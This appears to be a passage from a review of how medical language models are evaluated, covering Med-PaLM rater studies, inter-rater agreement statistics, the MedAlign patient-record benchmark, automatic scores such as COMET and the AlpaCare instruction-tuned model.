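The laypeople judged how well each answer addressed what the person wanted to know and how helpful it was, for example whether it made the next step clear. Before the main study, three clinicians rated the same trial answers, and the team revised the instructions until the clinicians' ratings converged.

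### Flan-PaLM, Med-PaLM and the clinicians compared

| Share of answers that, in the rater's view, ... | Flan-PaLM | Med-PaLM | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| agreed with the scientific consensus | 61.9% | 92.6% | 92.9% |
| showed correct recall of medical knowledge | 76.3% | 95.4% | 97.8% |
| left out important information | 47.6% | 15.3% | 11.1% |
| contained incorrect or inappropriate content | 16.1% | 18.7% | 1.4% |
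| could lead to harm | 29.7% | 5.9% | 5.7% |
| contained biased information | 7.9% | 0.8% | 1.4% |
| addressed the user's intent (lay raters) | 90.8% | 94.4% | 95.9% |
| were helpful (lay raters) | 60.6% | 80.3% | 91.1% |

The model with the best exam scores at the time gave potentially harmful answers to almost a third of ordinary health questions. Nearly half of its answers left out something important, which exam scores could not have revealed.

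Med-PaLM came close to the clinicians on consensus and harm, but not on incorrect or inappropriate content, where raters objected to about 26 of its 140 answers and only two of the clinicians'. This rate is higher than its 5.9% harm rate because the question about content covered anything that did not belong in the answer, from a dangerous error to a pointless aside. Dangerous errors and pointless asides should be counted separately, since a patient can ignore an aside.

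The near-tie on harm is based on about eight answers out of 140 from each side. The true rate could plausibly lie anywhere between 3% and 11%, so Med-PaLM might have been twice as risky as the clinicians or half as risky. The harm ratings were also rough estimates, because doctors' estimates of harm vary a lot even when they know the patient and the setting, as Singhal, Azizi and colleagues point out, and these raters knew neither. The bias figures are weaker still, because most questions did not mention any particular group of people.

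Each answer also had only one rater, so there is no way to calculate agreement between raters or to know how many of those eight answers a second clinician would also have called harmful.

### Why forty examples changed the ratings

The developers turned Flan-PaLM into Med-PaLM with a very light form of extra training called instruction prompt tuning. Unlike ordinary fine-tuning, this left the model's own 540 billion parameters unchanged. The developers trained only a short "soft prompt", a series of numerical vectors that the model processes as if they were words at the start of its input. They adjusted these vectors to make the desired answers more probable. An ordinary written prompt with instructions and sample answers follows the soft prompt, and the user's question comes last.

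Five clinicians in the United States and Britain wrote the desired answers to questions from the same three collections. They discarded any question for which they could not write an ideal answer, for instance because nobody knows the answer. That left 40 examples, none of which were among the 140 test questions.

Forty examples cannot teach a model much medicine, so Flan-PaLM probably already had most of the knowledge it needed, and the training changed how much of that knowledge it put into an answer. Singhal, Azizi and colleagues suggest that Med-PaLM learned to write in more detail, which would explain why it left out less and why its rate of incorrect content did not fall.

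Examples in the 2022 version fit this explanation. A physician answered "How can I stop diarrhoea?" in three sentences about fluids, light meals and avoiding one drug during an infection. Raters considered this answer incomplete. Med-PaLM also covered possible causes, lost salts, suitable foods and when to see a doctor. But its answer to a question about stress and nosebleeds made the same point about blood clotting in two successive sentences.

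The result also shows that ratings depend strongly on the form of an answer. The share of answers in line with the consensus rose by 31 percentage points even though the underlying model had not changed. A low rating for a free-text answer can therefore mean either that the model lacks the knowledge or that nobody has shown it what a good answer looks like.

### Med-PaLM 2 and the move to preferences

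Google built its next model, Med-PaLM 2, on a stronger base model, PaLM 2, with full fine-tuning on medical questions. In *Toward expert-level medical question answering with large language models*, Singhal, Tu and colleagues (2025) first repeated the earlier test on the same 140 questions, this time with three physicians rating each of the new model's answers. They found no statistically significant differences between Med-PaLM 2, Med-PaLM and physicians. Most answers now got the top rating on most criteria, so 140 questions were too few to separate the three.

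They therefore compared answers head to head on a larger set of 1,066 consumer questions. Physicians from a pool of 15 saw two answers in random order, without knowing their sources, and chose between them or declared a tie on each of nine points. These points came from the earlier form, with each pair of questions about correct and incorrect signs merged into one.

Raters preferred Med-PaLM 2's answers to the physicians' on eight of the nine points. On agreement with medical consensus, for example, they preferred the model's answer in 72.9% of comparisons, and the rest were ties or wins for the physician. The physicians again did better at avoiding inaccurate or irrelevant content.

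Ties mattered most in the comparison with the older Med-PaLM. Raters thought that Med-PaLM 2's answer had more inaccurate or irrelevant content in 18.4% of pairs and that Med-PaLM's did in 21.5%. The remaining pairs, about 60%, were ties. Med-PaLM 2's win rate on this measure is 54% if ties are excluded and 52% if each tie counts as half a win. The difference between the two models was not statistically significant under the team's own test.

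The physicians' answers had a median length of about 338 characters on the 140-question set, against 794 for Med-PaLM 2. A longer answer can show more knowledge and reasoning and is less likely to omit something, but it is more likely to include something unnecessary. The raters' judgements largely fit this pattern. Singhal, Tu and colleagues accept that length may have helped their model. The physicians had no time limit, but their only guidance about the reader was to write for a layperson of average reading ability, and many evidently thought a few sentences were enough.

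Length is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Med-PaLM 2's answers were also rated less likely to cause harm, although longer answers have more room for dangerous statements. In the first study, laypeople found the clinicians' answers helpful more often than Med-PaLM's, even though Med-PaLM's were longer. Comparing the model's answers with physicians' answers of similar length would have been more informative.

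### How far the Med-PaLM 2 raters agreed

Three raters judged each answer to the 140 questions, so the team could now measure agreement between raters. They reported it as very good on ten of the 12 rating questions and good on the other two. They used Randolph's kappa, which has the same formula as Cohen's but sets chance agreement at one divided by the number of options, so 0.5 for a yes/no question. The two doctors in the earlier example, who agreed on 90 answers out of 100, had a Cohen's kappa of 0.44, but their Randolph's kappa would be (0.90 − 0.50)/0.50, or 0.80.

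Singhal, Tu and colleagues chose Randolph's kappa because some faults were rare, which lowers Cohen's kappa. But Randolph's kappa can be high even when raters agree only by chance. Suppose two doctors each flag 5% of answers as harmful, at random. They will agree on 90.5% of the answers, nearly always because neither has flagged anything, and their Randolph's kappa will be 0.81. A high value therefore shows that raters seldom disagreed, but not that they could identify the same bad answers.

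These agreement figures also apply only to the ratings of single answers. The best-known claim about Med-PaLM 2, that physicians preferred its answers to those of other physicians, rests on the 1,066 comparisons. Each comparison had one rating, and the team did not measure how far physicians agreed in their preferences.

### Questions from the bedside

A smaller trial used harder and more realistic questions. Between 2017 and 2018, specialists at Stanford sent questions about their patients to a consultation service. Clinicians with no access to the model chose 20 of these questions. Med-PaLM 2, which could now search the web, answered each one, as did a specialist in the relevant field and a generalist. Eleven other generalists and one other specialist then ranked the three answers by usefulness.

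Both groups of raters preferred the specialist's answer to the model's about 60% of the time. The specialists preferred the model's answer to the generalist's 65% of the time, while the generalists rated the two about equally. Singhal, Tu and colleagues conclude that evaluations will need more specialised raters as models improve. However, only one specialist rated each question, so 65% is 13 of 20 questions. If the specialists had no real preference, a split at least that uneven would occur about a quarter of the time.

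### Rating practice across the field

Google's studies had more raters and questions than most. Tam, Sivarajkumar and colleagues (2024), in *A framework for human evaluation of large language models in healthcare*, reviewed 142 studies in which people had judged a model's output. Most had 20 or fewer evaluators and 100 or fewer outputs. Studies of clinical decision support, where a mistake could do the most damage, were particularly small, with a median of two evaluators and 22 outputs, probably because qualified specialists are expensive and hard to recruit.

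Only 41 of the 142 studies (29%) stated that evaluators did not know the source of the answers. In 20, the evaluators knew the source, and the rest mostly gave no information. Few studies described the instructions they gave to evaluators, so Tam and colleagues could not tell whether training had been adequate. In their list of the most common statistical methods, 17 studies used the t-test, typically to compare a model with a human benchmark. Five used Cohen's kappa and three used the intraclass correlation, both measures of agreement. Some studies may have used rarer measures of agreement, but reporting one was clearly not routine.

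Nearly two years later, Yang, Ko and Woo (2026), in *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care*, found much the same. By "reliability" they mean how far people can trust a model's answers, not how far raters agree. Of the 71 studies they reviewed, 47 had five or fewer evaluators, and 22 of those had only one or two. In 51 studies, all the evaluators were clinicians from a single specialty. Only two studies used a validated instrument on its own, while most used rating scales or scoring schemes the researchers had designed themselves.

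Their review also shows that the labels mean little without definitions. "Usefulness" could mean relevance, completeness or clarity, depending on the study, and five studies did not define what they were rating. Only two of the 26 studies about clinical work assessed whether an answer could cause harm. In some of the others, clinicians judged whether patients would understand an answer, which patients could have judged better themselves.

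### QUEST and "instruction understanding"

Tam and colleagues sorted everything that their 142 studies had rated into 17 dimensions under five headings, whose initials spell QUEST.

| Heading | Dimensions |
|---|---|
| Quality of information | Accuracy, relevance, currency (being up to date), comprehensiveness, consistency across similar questions, agreement with established facts, usefulness |
| Understanding and reasoning | Understanding, reasoning |
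| Expression style and persona | Clarity, empathy |
| Safety and harm | Bias, harm, self-awareness (recognising its own limits), fabrication or plagiarism |
| Trust and confidence | Trust, satisfaction |

Evaluators are meant to choose the dimensions that suit the task. For clinical uses, Tam and colleagues recommend at least 130 outputs and six trained evaluators. They based these numbers mainly on the upper end of the range used in earlier studies, not on a calculation of how many ratings it takes to detect a given difference.

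"Understanding" here means interpreting the user's question correctly. Pujol, Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Four general‐purpose large language models*, call it "instruction understanding" in their adapted version, which has 13 dimensions. Three knee surgeons, all co-authors, rated the answers that ChatGPT-5, Claude 4, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 gave to 20 questions about knee replacement, without knowing which model had written which. All three gave every answer 5 out of 5 for instruction understanding.

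That result is much weaker than it sounds, because none of the 13 dimensions covers whether an answer kept to the requested length. The prompt had asked for two or three sentences if possible and no more than seven. QUEST has the same gap. In the invented warfarin case, the six-paragraph essay on urinary infections could lose marks for relevance or clarity, but it would do well on understanding, and no dimension covers whether it met the doctor's request for two sentences. Anyone who wants to measure clinical instruction-following with QUEST needs to add a question about the requested form.

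The surgeons' other ratings were also close to the maximum, and the models' overall averages ranged only from 4.62 to 4.77. The surgeons then picked the best of the four answers to each question. They picked Claude 4's answer most often, although Gemini 2.5 had the highest average rating. All three surgeons picked the same answer for one of the 20 questions, and exactly two agreed on 12. Random picks would, on average, produce agreement among all three on 1.25 questions and between exactly two on 11.25. The surgeons' picks are therefore no evidence that they shared a view of which answer was best.

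The surgeons agreed well on accuracy, with an intraclass correlation of 0.87, where 1 is perfect. They could check accuracy against the published conclusions of an international meeting of joint-replacement experts. They had no such standard for "best", and some may have valued brevity and others detail.

### When experts disagree

Low agreement is common even when the subject seems factual. In *Development and evaluation of a lightweight large language model chatbot*, experts from several professions made 3,757 gradings of answers to questions about medicines. Their agreement was barely above chance, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two raters) of 0.11. This figure alone can't distinguish careless grading from hard questions. (The paper's chatbot, Med-Pal, is unrelated to Med-PaLM.)

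In the warfarin case, suppose a rater has read only the January list of medicines and so marks the answer "Yes, warfarin. Together they raise her risk of bleeding" as wrong. This is an error, and he would withdraw the mark if shown the March entry. Now suppose the model adds, "Choose a different antibiotic." One doctor approves. Another would prescribe the original antibiotic and check her blood clotting more often, because the alternatives suit this patient badly. Both have read the record and can defend their view, so their disagreement reflects real clinical uncertainty.

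Disagreement can also come from the rating form. If it doesn't specify who a "complete" answer is for, one doctor may imagine a worried patient and another a colleague, so they may rate the same answer differently even if they agree about the medicine. Yang, Ko and Woo found that researchers often attributed differences between their raters to vague boundaries between grades and a lack of training.

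Real uncertainty can arise because the evidence doesn't settle the matter, or because the right advice depends on facts about the patient that the question leaves out. Singhal, Azizi and colleagues add that medical consensus changes over time and may not exist for groups that researchers have neglected. They also note that judgements of harm can vary with a rater's location and cultural background; their own panel worked in three countries.

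For five of the 20 answers that specialists wrote to the Stanford questions, at least three of the 11 generalists thought that the answer could harm a patient. The specialists who rated the same answers saw possible harm in only two. The counts alone don't show whether the generalists mistook unfamiliar but correct advice for a danger or the specialists were too comfortable with the habits of their own field.

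A study can better identify why raters disagree by asking them for reasons and by showing them some answers again weeks later. A rater who contradicts an earlier verdict is probably guessing or applying an unclear rule. If two raters still differ after reading each other's reasons and the relevant guideline, their disagreement is more likely to reflect real uncertainty about the answer.

Rater error and real disagreement also need different remedies. Clear definitions, worked examples, a practice round and extra raters all reduce errors. If each rater independently overlooks a dangerous statement 20% of the time, a majority vote among three will overlook it only about 10% of the time. But extra raters do not resolve a real split in medical opinion, and only show its size more precisely. When opinion is split, the study should supply the missing details about the patient where it can, and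 otherwise report how opinion divided. It can also offer raters a "no consensus" option, as the Med-PaLM form did. The study should report those ratings separately, because an answer on an unsettled question is different from one that contradicts settled medicine. Both count as failures to agree with the consensus in the 61.9% figure for Flan-PaLM.

Tam and colleagues recommend that evaluators discuss their differences, revise the guidelines and rate again until they reach a consensus, such as a Cohen's kappa of 0.7. This is sensible when evaluators disagree because they misread a record or because the criteria are vague. When the right answer is uncertain, it can produce a consensus that doctors outside the panel do not share. If six doctors in ten would change the antibiotic and four would keep it, a panel that must agree will probably settle on changing it and mark a model wrong for giving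 the minority's defensible advice.

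## MedAlign and clinicians' own instructions over patient records

For their MedAlign benchmark, Fleming and colleagues at Stanford gave each model a real patient's record and one of the clinicians' instructions described earlier, and had other clinicians judge the answers. The consumer questions in the Med-PaLM studies, by contrast, were not about a particular patient, so the models did not have to look anything up.

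### From 1,314 instructions to 303 scored ones

Hospitals restrict who may read patient records, which limits how many clinicians can help write instructions about them. The Stanford team avoided this limit by collecting the instructions first and then finding suitable patients.

1. Fifteen clinicians filled in an online form without seeing any record. It asked them to picture a typical case from their own practice and write an instruction that would make their work easier. They also described the situation they had in mind and noted whether the instruction would suit patients in general. They wrote 1,314 instructions.
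2. The team removed near-duplicates, meaning instructions with a ROUGE-L overlap above 0.7, which left 983. Of these, 407 suited patients in general, and only those went on to the next step.
3. A search program looked for a suitable patient for each of the 407 among 77,200 records. It used BM25, a standard method that ranks documents by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight. Team members checked up to five results per instruction and stopped at the first relevant one. They found a match for 303 instructions and discarded the rest.
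4. Clinicians read each matched record and wrote a short reference answer, as if someone had given the instruction at the moment the record ended. Nobody answered an instruction they had written themselves.

Fleming and colleagues' main comparison overstates how well the search worked. It sets a 74% success rate for the search against 38% for records picked at random, but the 74% is the share of instructions with at least one relevant record among five, while the 38% is the share of single random records that were relevant. The fairer figure for the search is 59%, the share of instructions for which its first result was relevant.

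The 303 instructions draw on 276 patient records. Each record is a single text file of visits, test results, prescriptions and notes in chronological order. Half of the records are longer than about 64,000 tokens, roughly the length of a short novel, and the longest has almost 500,000.

### What the clinicians asked for

| Type of instruction | All 983 | The 303 with answers | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
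| Retrieve and summarise | 667 | 223 | Summarise the latest annual check-up |
| Care planning | 136 | 22 | Summarise the asthma care plan, with tests and treatments |
| Calculation and scoring | 70 | 13 | Estimate the risk of a stroke in the next week |
| Diagnosis support | 33 | 4 | Suggest possible diagnoses from the notes |
| Translation | 2 | 0 | Put scan instructions into French |
| Other | 75 | 41 | Say which patients to discharge first today |

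Retrieval and summary make up 68% of the instructions. Fleming and colleagues count diagnosis support and care planning, a combined 17%, as the part that resembles exam questions such as those in MedQA. That figure overstates the resemblance, since the asthma example mostly asks for a summary of what is already in the record. Among the 303 instructions that the models had to answer, the two categories make up only 9%.

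### Three grounds for calling an answer wrong

Nine clinicians judged the models' answers with the complete record in front of them. They didn't know which model had written which answer, and the order changed with every instruction. They marked an answer incorrect if it met at least one of three conditions:

- It was clinically inappropriate, given the information in the record.
- It contained an error serious enough to change the clinical interpretation.
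- It did not address the instruction.

Every other answer counted as correct. The clinicians also ranked the answers to each instruction by how relevant and appropriate they were, with ties allowed. Three clinicians judged the answers to each of 50 instructions, and one judged the answers to each of the other 253.

The three conditions do not cover the form of the answer, so the six-paragraph essay in the invented warfarin case would pass. In the real study, one instruction asked whether a patient had ever been on a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol. One version of GPT-4 replied with a long paragraph that also covered her hip pain, a blood clot in her calf and an operation on a fatty lump, then broke off mid-sentence at the length limit. The clinician marked it correct because it established that she had taken statins. Raters could penalise such an answer in the rankings, but not in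 the percentage correct.

### Results in 2023

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context. GPT-4's context of about 32,000 tokens could hold a fifth of the MedAlign records in full. The three small open models, two versions of Vicuna and one of MPT, had room for about 2,000 tokens, too few for any of the records. When a record was too long, the team kept only the most recent part.

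They also ran GPT-4 in two other ways. In one, it received only 2,000 tokens, like the open models. In the other, it processed the whole record in pieces of about 30,000 tokens, from oldest to newest, and kept or revised its answer after each piece.

| Model | Record text available | Correct, all 303 | Correct, 259 never blocked | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, in pieces | Whole record | 65.0% | 68.3% | 65.8% |
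| GPT-4 | 32,000 tokens | 60.1% | 69.9% | 67.6% |
| GPT-4 | 2,000 tokens | 51.8% | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| Vicuna-13B | 2,000 tokens | 35.0% | 35.9% | 40.1% |
| Vicuna-7B | 2,000 tokens | 33.3% | 34.4% | 39.8% |
| MPT-7B-Instruct | 2,000 tokens | 31.7% | 30.5% | 26.9% |

The win rates come from the clinicians' rankings on all 303 instructions and leave out ties. Clinicians strongly preferred GPT-4 to the open models, even when GPT-4 received no more of the record than those models did. The open models' accuracy scores are too close to rank them, because a score of about a third on 303 instructions has a margin of error of roughly five percentage points either way.

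The table has two columns for correctness because of a content filter. The team used GPT-4 through Microsoft's cloud service, which screens text for sexual, violent and other harmful content. The filter blocked at least one version of GPT-4 on 44 instructions, probably because medical records describe anatomy. For example, a note about an infant's difficulty with breastfeeding could trigger it. The team counted the resulting error messages as incorrect answers.

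Converting the percentages into counts gives 182 correct answers for GPT-4 with a 32,000-token context, including only one on the 44 instructions affected by the filter. The version that read in pieces got 197 right, including 20 of the 44, because it could keep its earlier answer when the filter blocked one piece. On the other 259 instructions, the ordinary version got 181 right and the version that read in pieces got 177, so the latter's overall lead came entirely from the filter.

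The filter also made a longer context look much less useful than it was. Increasing the context from 2,000 to 32,000 tokens raised GPT-4's score by 8 points on all 303 instructions, but by 17 points on the 259 that the filter didn't block. For a hospital using that service in 2023, 60.1% was the relevant score, since its doctors would have received the error messages too. The 69.9% score is a better measure of what the model could do with a record.

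Reading the whole record did not improve accuracy further. On the longest quarter of the records, again excluding the blocked instructions, GPT-4 got 62.9% right when it read the record in pieces and 72.6% when it saw only the most recent 32,000 tokens. This may be partly because recent notes often repeat the important history, and partly because each new piece gives a model another chance to spoil a good answer. Reading in pieces also produced much longer answers, with a median of 177 tokens, compared with 52 for the ordinary version and 43 for the clinicians.

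### Easy and hard instructions

GPT-4 did best on care planning, the work that most resembles an exam. When it read the records in pieces, it got 20 of the 22 care-planning instructions right (91%), but only 145 of the 223 retrieval and summarisation instructions (65%). The care-planning group is small, and raters may accept any of several reasonable plans, whereas a question about a date or a dose has one right answer. Still, a hospital that judged GPT-4 by its skill at clinical decisions would have overestimated how well it retrieved and summarised information, which clinicians most often wanted it to do.

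All six sets of answers failed on the same 33 instructions. Several would be simple for a person with access to the record, such as giving the latest result of a common kidney test, naming the doctor who referred the patient or finding the emergency contact's phone number. For some instructions, the answer was missing from the record after it was shortened to fit the model's context. For others, the full record may not have contained the answer either.

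All six models were correct on 22 instructions. One asked whether the patient had ever reported feeling unsafe at home, and another whether the patient had an active chronic viral infection. For most patients the answer to both is no. A model with a context of 2,000 tokens can process only about 3% of a typical record, but it can often get such questions right by answering no, even without the relevant part of the record. The small models probably got some of their correct answers this way. A fairer test would include enough patients for whom the answer is yes.

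### Can an automatic score replace the clinicians?

Reading a record to answer one question can take a clinician half an hour or more, so Fleming and colleagues tested whether automatic scores would rank the answers as clinicians had. For each instruction, they measured the agreement between the two rankings with Kendall's tau, then averaged the results.

| Comparison with a clinician's ranking | Average Kendall's tau | 95% interval |
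|---|---|---|
| Another clinician | 0.44 | 0.34 to 0.53 |
| COMET | 0.37 | 0.33 to 0.41 |
| BERTScore | 0.34 | 0.30 to 0.38 |
| METEOR | 0.32 | 0.28 to 0.36 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.27 | 0.23 to 0.31 |
| UniEval coherence | 0.09 | 0.04 to 0.13 |

COMET is a language model trained to score machine translations. MedAlign used it to compare each answer with the clinician's reference answer and with passages retrieved from the record. BERTScore uses only the reference answer but, unlike ROUGE-L, gives credit for words with similar meanings.

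COMET's ranking matches a clinician's almost as closely as two clinicians' rankings match each other. Six answers form 15 pairs, and if there are no ties, a tau of 0.44 means that two clinicians put about 11 of them in the same order. COMET's order matches a clinician's on about 10 pairs, and a random order would match on 7.5 on average.

This doesn't show that COMET is nearly as good as a clinician. When two clinicians disagree, either may have made a mistake. A perfect metric would be free of errors, so it should agree with a clinician more often than another clinician does. The tau of 0.44 between clinicians is therefore a modest standard, and nobody knows how much higher a very good metric could score.

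COMET's agreement with clinicians also depends on which models it compares. It consistently rated GPT-4 above the open models, as clinicians did, but it was unreliable when the models were closer in quality. Across all 303 instructions, COMET rated GPT-4 with a 2,000-token context level with GPT-4 with a 32,000-token context, although clinicians clearly preferred the answers from the longer context.

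The team then added three models that no clinician had rated, including Llama 2 13B Chat, a general model with a context of about 4,000 tokens. It had a higher win rate than any version of GPT-4 when the full set was scored with COMET. Once the team removed the 44 instructions affected by the filter, GPT-4 with 32,000 tokens came first, which Fleming and colleagues take as support for using COMET. But Llama 2 13B Chat was still ahead of the other two versions of GPT-4. It may really have been better, or something about its style may have raised its COMET scores, and clinicians would have to rate its responses to find out which.

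The evidence justifies using COMET to separate models that differ greatly in quality, or to discard weak versions during development, but not to rank models that are close in quality. No ranking, including one based on COMET, can show that an answer is safe to use.

### Medically tuned versions of Llama 2

In the comparison most relevant to medical LLMs, Fleming and colleagues used only automatic scores, COMET and BERTScore, to compare four medically tuned models with Meta's general Llama 2 Chat models of the same size. The medical models were AlpaCare in two sizes, whose developers had tested it on medical instructions without patient records, and the larger Clinical Camel and Med42. The general model scored higher in most of the comparisons.

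MedAlign suggests that medical instruction tuning at the time favoured short inputs and exam questions, and that this made models worse at working through long records. This is plausible, because a model trained on hundred-word questions has had little training in ignoring thousands of words of irrelevant notes.

There are several reasons for caution, however. The clinicians did not read any of these answers. COMET had given a surprisingly high score to one of the Llama 2 Chat models, so if it favours their style, the medical models were at a disadvantage. The differences were also small. The COMET scores ranged from roughly 0.54 to 0.60, and the team had calculated that the benchmark could reliably detect only differences of about 0.05 or more. With only four medical models, most of them could easily have lost by chance.

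The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of medical training, because Llama 2 Chat had been through Meta's own extensive instruction tuning. It tests which of two kinds of tuning works better on this task, and doesn't show that medical data damaged a model that could already do the task well. Llama 2 also has a context of about 4,000 tokens, so only a small part of most records could fit in the context of either kind of model.

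Later work gives some support to the explanation about short inputs. In *TIMER* (2025), researchers tuned models on instructions about long patient records and tested them on MedAlign. The tuned model did better than its base model and a version tuned on medical question answering. If this result holds up, medical tuning can help with records when the training examples resemble the task. But the scores again came from automatic measures, including METEOR, whose correlation with clinicians' judgements was only 0.32 (tau).

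### One hospital and imperfect matches

All the clinicians and patients came from one academic medical centre. Three specialties (internal medicine, radiology and neurology) supplied 92% of the original 1,314 instructions, and one clinician wrote 278 of them. Primary care supplied only three instructions. Fleming and colleagues report that clinicians accepted 83% of the models' answers to primary care instructions and 39% of their answers to cardiologists' instructions, but the first figure covers at most 18 answers.

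The patients were not typical of the United States either. About 16% were Asian and 5% Black, compared with 6% and 14% nationally. When GPT-4 read the records in pieces, clinicians judged 87% of its answers about Asian patients correct, but 57% of those about white patients. The team describes differences by race as minimal because only two of the many comparisons were statistically significant, but a 30-point gap is large. The search had matched different instructions to the two groups, so the gap may be unrelated to race.

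*Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) suggests that models produce both useful answers and serious mistakes outside Stanford too. Several open models that a hospital can run on its own computers accurately found information in patients' records in response to clinical questions, but they also made clinically significant errors. The researchers recommend them only as support for clinicians.

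How the team matched instructions to records probably matters more than where the records came from. A clinician who asks a question at work has a particular patient in mind and a reason for asking, but in MedAlign the clinician wrote for an imagined patient and the search supplied a different one. Some of the resulting pairs look odd. One instruction asked for the dose of a contrast agent and a link to the hospital's internal wiki, which a patient's record would not normally contain, yet clinicians marked all six answers correct. Another asked for personal details to be removed from a set of research reports that may not have been in the record. A rater's verdict on such a pair depends largely on how they think a model should respond to an impossible request.

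The matching process also left out the 576 instructions that clinicians had written for patients with particular conditions or treatments. These probably include many of the more specialised requests, so the scores apply mainly to general ones. Only four instructions concerned diagnosis, too few to show much about how well the models do it. GPT-4 got two of the four right with a context of 32,000 tokens and three with 2,000.

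### Newer models

Few people would now choose the models scored in 2023, but researchers still use the data. *Stability-Aware Prompt Optimization for Clinical Data Abstraction* (2026), for example, uses the clinicians' verdicts to test whether a model can judge if an answer is correct. Because MedAlign is for testing only and researchers must sign an agreement to get it, its questions are less likely than MedQA's to have ended up in a model's training data.

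*Inhibitory Attention for Clinical Long-Context Reasoning* (2026) examines how the accuracy of the six old sets of answers varies with the position of the evidence in the record. It measures accuracy by how closely an answer matches the reference answer, rather than by the clinicians' verdicts. Five of the six sets came from models that were given only the end of most records, so if those models did badly on early evidence, the cause may be that it was never in their input.

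*Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* (Bedi, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models from 2024 and early 2025 on 149 of the MedAlign instructions. Each model could take in at least 128,000 tokens, enough for about three-quarters of the original records. Scores, out of a maximum of 1, ranged from about 0.67 for GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 to about 0.82 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

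A panel of three language models rated each answer for accuracy, completeness and clarity, and the score of 0.82 is the average of their nine ratings. It isn't the percentage of answers that were correct, so it can't be compared with GPT-4's 69.9%. Across the study's free-text tests, clarity ratings averaged between 4.7 and 5.0 out of 5, which raised every model's score. The three graders were also among the nine models tested. The top two and bottom two models on MedAlign stayed the same when the make-up of the panel changed, but no clinicians checked the panel's ratings on this benchmark.

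The same study tested three small models that are cheaper to run. MedGemma-4b, a medical model from Google, scored 2.08 out of 5 on MedAlign, while the general models Qwen-2.5-7B and Phi-3.5-mini scored 3.22 and 3.07. MedGemma's weakness seems to be specific to this kind of task, because it matched Qwen at writing clinical notes from conversations between doctors and patients. The three models differ in base model and size, so this result, like the Llama 2 comparison, can't show what effect medical training had.

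*Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026) ran a related test with other data. Fourteen models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, had to search a patient's record and question the patient. Each model went through 324 four-turn sessions in English and again in Chinese, and could use its tools up to 16 times per turn. GPT-5.4 mini graded the answers and agreed with trained annotators on 95% of the criteria. That check covered only GLM-5's answers, so it doesn't show whether GPT-5.4 mini, which was one of the fourteen models tested, graded its own answers too generously.

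Another kind of test requires a model to act on what it finds. In *PhysicianBench*, Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues let models work in a simulated record system, where a task might involve finding a patient's cholesterol results, estimating the risk of heart disease and ordering a suitable drug. Each model tried every task three times. On an average attempt, GPT-5.5 completed 46.3% of the tasks and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 31.7%. GPT-5.5 succeeded at least once on 57.4% of the tasks but all three times on only 28.0%, so on many tasks a doctor could not rely on it to repeat a success.

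## AlpaCare and the comparison of medical models with general ones

When the MedAlign team tested medically tuned models on patient records, AlpaCare was among those that mostly scored below Meta's general Llama 2 Chat. Its developers, Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2025), however, report in *AlpaCare* that it follows medical instructions far better than earlier medical models and also does better outside medicine. They tested it on exam questions, free-text instructions and general tasks, where its lead ranged from nothing to very large.

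### From 167 tasks to 52,000

Zhang and colleagues argue that earlier medical models followed instructions badly because their training instructions hardly varied. To measure variety, they took the 20 most common verbs in each dataset's instructions, along with each verb's four most common objects, and calculated the entropy of these verb-object pairs. Entropy is zero if every instruction uses the same verb and object, and 80 equally common pairs would give log₂ 80, or about 6.3. The instructions used to train ChatDoctor and MedAlpaca scored 0, and those used to train AlpaCare scored 5.57.

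A clinician first wrote 167 tasks that varied in topic, type, difficulty and who was asking, such as a patient, student or researcher. One task, for a pharmacy student, was to sort penicillin, lamivudine and fluconazole into antibiotics, antivirals and antifungals. The team repeatedly showed GPT-4 three of the tasks and had it write 12 new ones. They removed instructions that overlapped too closely with others (a ROUGE-L score above 0.7) and had GPT-3.5-turbo, a cheaper OpenAI model, write the responses. This produced 52,000 pairs of instructions and responses for about $1,400. Having GPT-4 write the responses would have cost about $15,000. The team then tuned Meta's LLaMA models on the pairs.

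One clinician checked 50 of the responses and judged 49 correct. Zhang and colleagues take this as proof of high quality, but with one error in 50, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as about 11%, which would mean more than 5,000 wrong responses in the training data. Zhang and colleagues report that everything beyond the 167 tasks came from the two OpenAI models, but *Refining medical large language models* (Alqahtani, 2025) describes the dataset as drawn from textbooks, guidelines and patient records, among other sources.

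### One model, three kinds of test

The comparison included five other models built on LLaMA. Alpaca is a general model, tuned on 52,000 machine-written instructions about many subjects. ChatDoctor, MedAlpaca and Baize-Healthcare were trained on medical dialogues or question-and-answer pairs. PMC-LLaMA was further pre-trained on 4.8 million papers and 30,000 textbooks before tuning.

For the free-text tests, the models answered 1,000 patient questions from iCliniq, an online medical service, and MedInstruct-test, a set of 216 instructions that clinicians wrote for the study. GPT-3.5-turbo compared each answer with one from a commercial model (text-davinci-003, GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4 or Claude 2) and chose the better one. It made each comparison twice, with the order of the answers swapped. Zhang and colleagues calculated win rates using the method from AlpacaEval, a general test, and do not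 explain how they counted ties.

| Model (7 billion parameters) | MedQA accuracy | iCliniq win rate | MedInstruct-test win rate, as published | MedInstruct-test win rate, recomputed | Average on general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 35.7% | 24.4% | 22.5% | 20.7% | 30.4 |
| ChatDoctor | 34.3% | 14.5% | 18.2% | 21.9% | 28.8 |
| MedAlpaca | 38.4% | 20.8% | 28.1% | 35.5% | 30.7 |
| PMC-LLaMA | 34.2% | 5.5% | 4.6% | 3.6% | 21.6 |
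| Baize-Healthcare | 34.5% | 29.5% | 26.6% | 23.8% | 27.1 |
| AlpaCare | 35.5% | 53.6% | 53.5% | 53.5% | 37.0 |

On MedQA, AlpaCare was level with the general Alpaca and 2.9 points behind MedAlpaca. All six models scored only 9 to 13 points above random guessing among four options. Zhang and colleagues report that AlpaCare had the best average across five medical benchmarks, but one of these was a summarisation test scored by ROUGE-L. AlpaCare got 29.0 on that test and MedAlpaca 11.0. On the four multiple-choice tests alone, AlpaCare averaged 43.6%, MedAlpaca 43.2% and Alpaca 42.4%. By this measure, the model learned almost no more medicine from 52,000 medical instructions than from general ones.

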